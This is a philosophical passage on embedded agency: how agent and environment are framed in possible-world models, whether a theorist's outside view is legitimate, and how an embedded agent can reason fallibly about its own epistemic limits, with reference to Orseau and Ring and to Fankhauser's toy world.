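The same set of worlds can have many frames. In the row of ten lamps where three belong to an agent and the laws make all the others match them, only eight states are possible. In one frame, the agent chooses among eight patterns and the environment has only one option, so the agent controls everything and observes nothing of interest. A second frame gives the environment the eight options and the agent only one, so the agent observes everything and controls nothing. Both frames fit the list of possible states equally well. To prefer one, a theorist has to say whether the other lamps follow the agent's or the reverse.

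Swapping the agent and environment in any frame also produces a frame. The environment's possibilities become the options, so the weather controls the rain and cannot observe the umbrella. This symmetry supports the view that what an agent can observe is a relation between the two sides, because the formalism doesn't mark either one as the knower. But the theorist still has to decide that an agent can choose freely among the rows, and that every row can occur with every column. In a deterministic world where the agent and its surroundings share a past, some combinations might never occur.

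### Is the outside view harmless?

A theorist who writes down the set of all possible worlds seems to have the outside view that she says embedded agents lack. She can see that two worlds differ when the agent inside cannot tell them apart, and she can compare its answers with the facts. She is like Alexei looking at a game on his screen. If the arguments for the limits of embedded agents required someone to have such a view of our world, they would be self-refuting.

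Most of these results can be proved without knowing which world is actual. A proof about inference devices or toy particles shows what would be true in any world that meets certain conditions. The theorist has complete access to the world she describes because she stipulated it, just as a programmer has complete access to a simulated grid. Emmy could prove the same theorems inside her own world. She would need a symbol for the set of all possible histories, but she would not have to list them.

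An embedded agent who applies a theorem about these limits to herself might be wrong about whether its conditions hold. The argument from counting states applies only if the world has more possible states than she does, and Wolpert's theorem about two devices applies only if their setups are independent. Her evidence for these conditions comes through her own sensors and memory, so her conclusion that she is limited is fallible. But it doesn't undermine its own premises, as the claim that nobody can know anything would. She concludes only that no embedded agent has *guaranteed* answers, and she can consistently admit that this conclusion is not guaranteed.

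The outside view is harder to justify when a theory is supposed to guide the design of real agents. Orseau and Ring define the best agent by the probabilities ρ. If ρ were the true description of how our universe develops, the definition would rely on access that embedded designers lack. They suggest interpreting ρ as the designers' own prior, based on what they know, and admit that we have little insight into the real universe. On that interpretation, the "best" agent is only the one its designers should expect to do best. If their prior leaves out the true world, the designers themselves have the problem of missing hypotheses, and the agent may do badly.

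The same restriction applies to the variation test, and an embedded agent can carry out only half of it. The robot can install a second camera, move across the street or ask another robot what it sees. If one of these reveals the machine behind its lens, the robot learns that the limit was not a feature of its whole world. But it cannot keep itself fixed and replace the world, except in imagination. If every camera it tries shows the same pictures, it will not know whether there is no machine or the machine covers them all.

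Fankhauser and colleagues ask whether the agents in their toy world would be justified in believing in properties that are visible only from outside. Such an agent has some reason to believe in them, since after two measurements it can work out the position and momentum that a particle had in between. A simple explanation of its readings would be that the particle always has both. But another agent could hold that a particle has a definite position or momentum only when it is measured, and devise laws that predict the same readings. Fankhauser and colleagues know that this second agent would be wrong because they designed the toy world.
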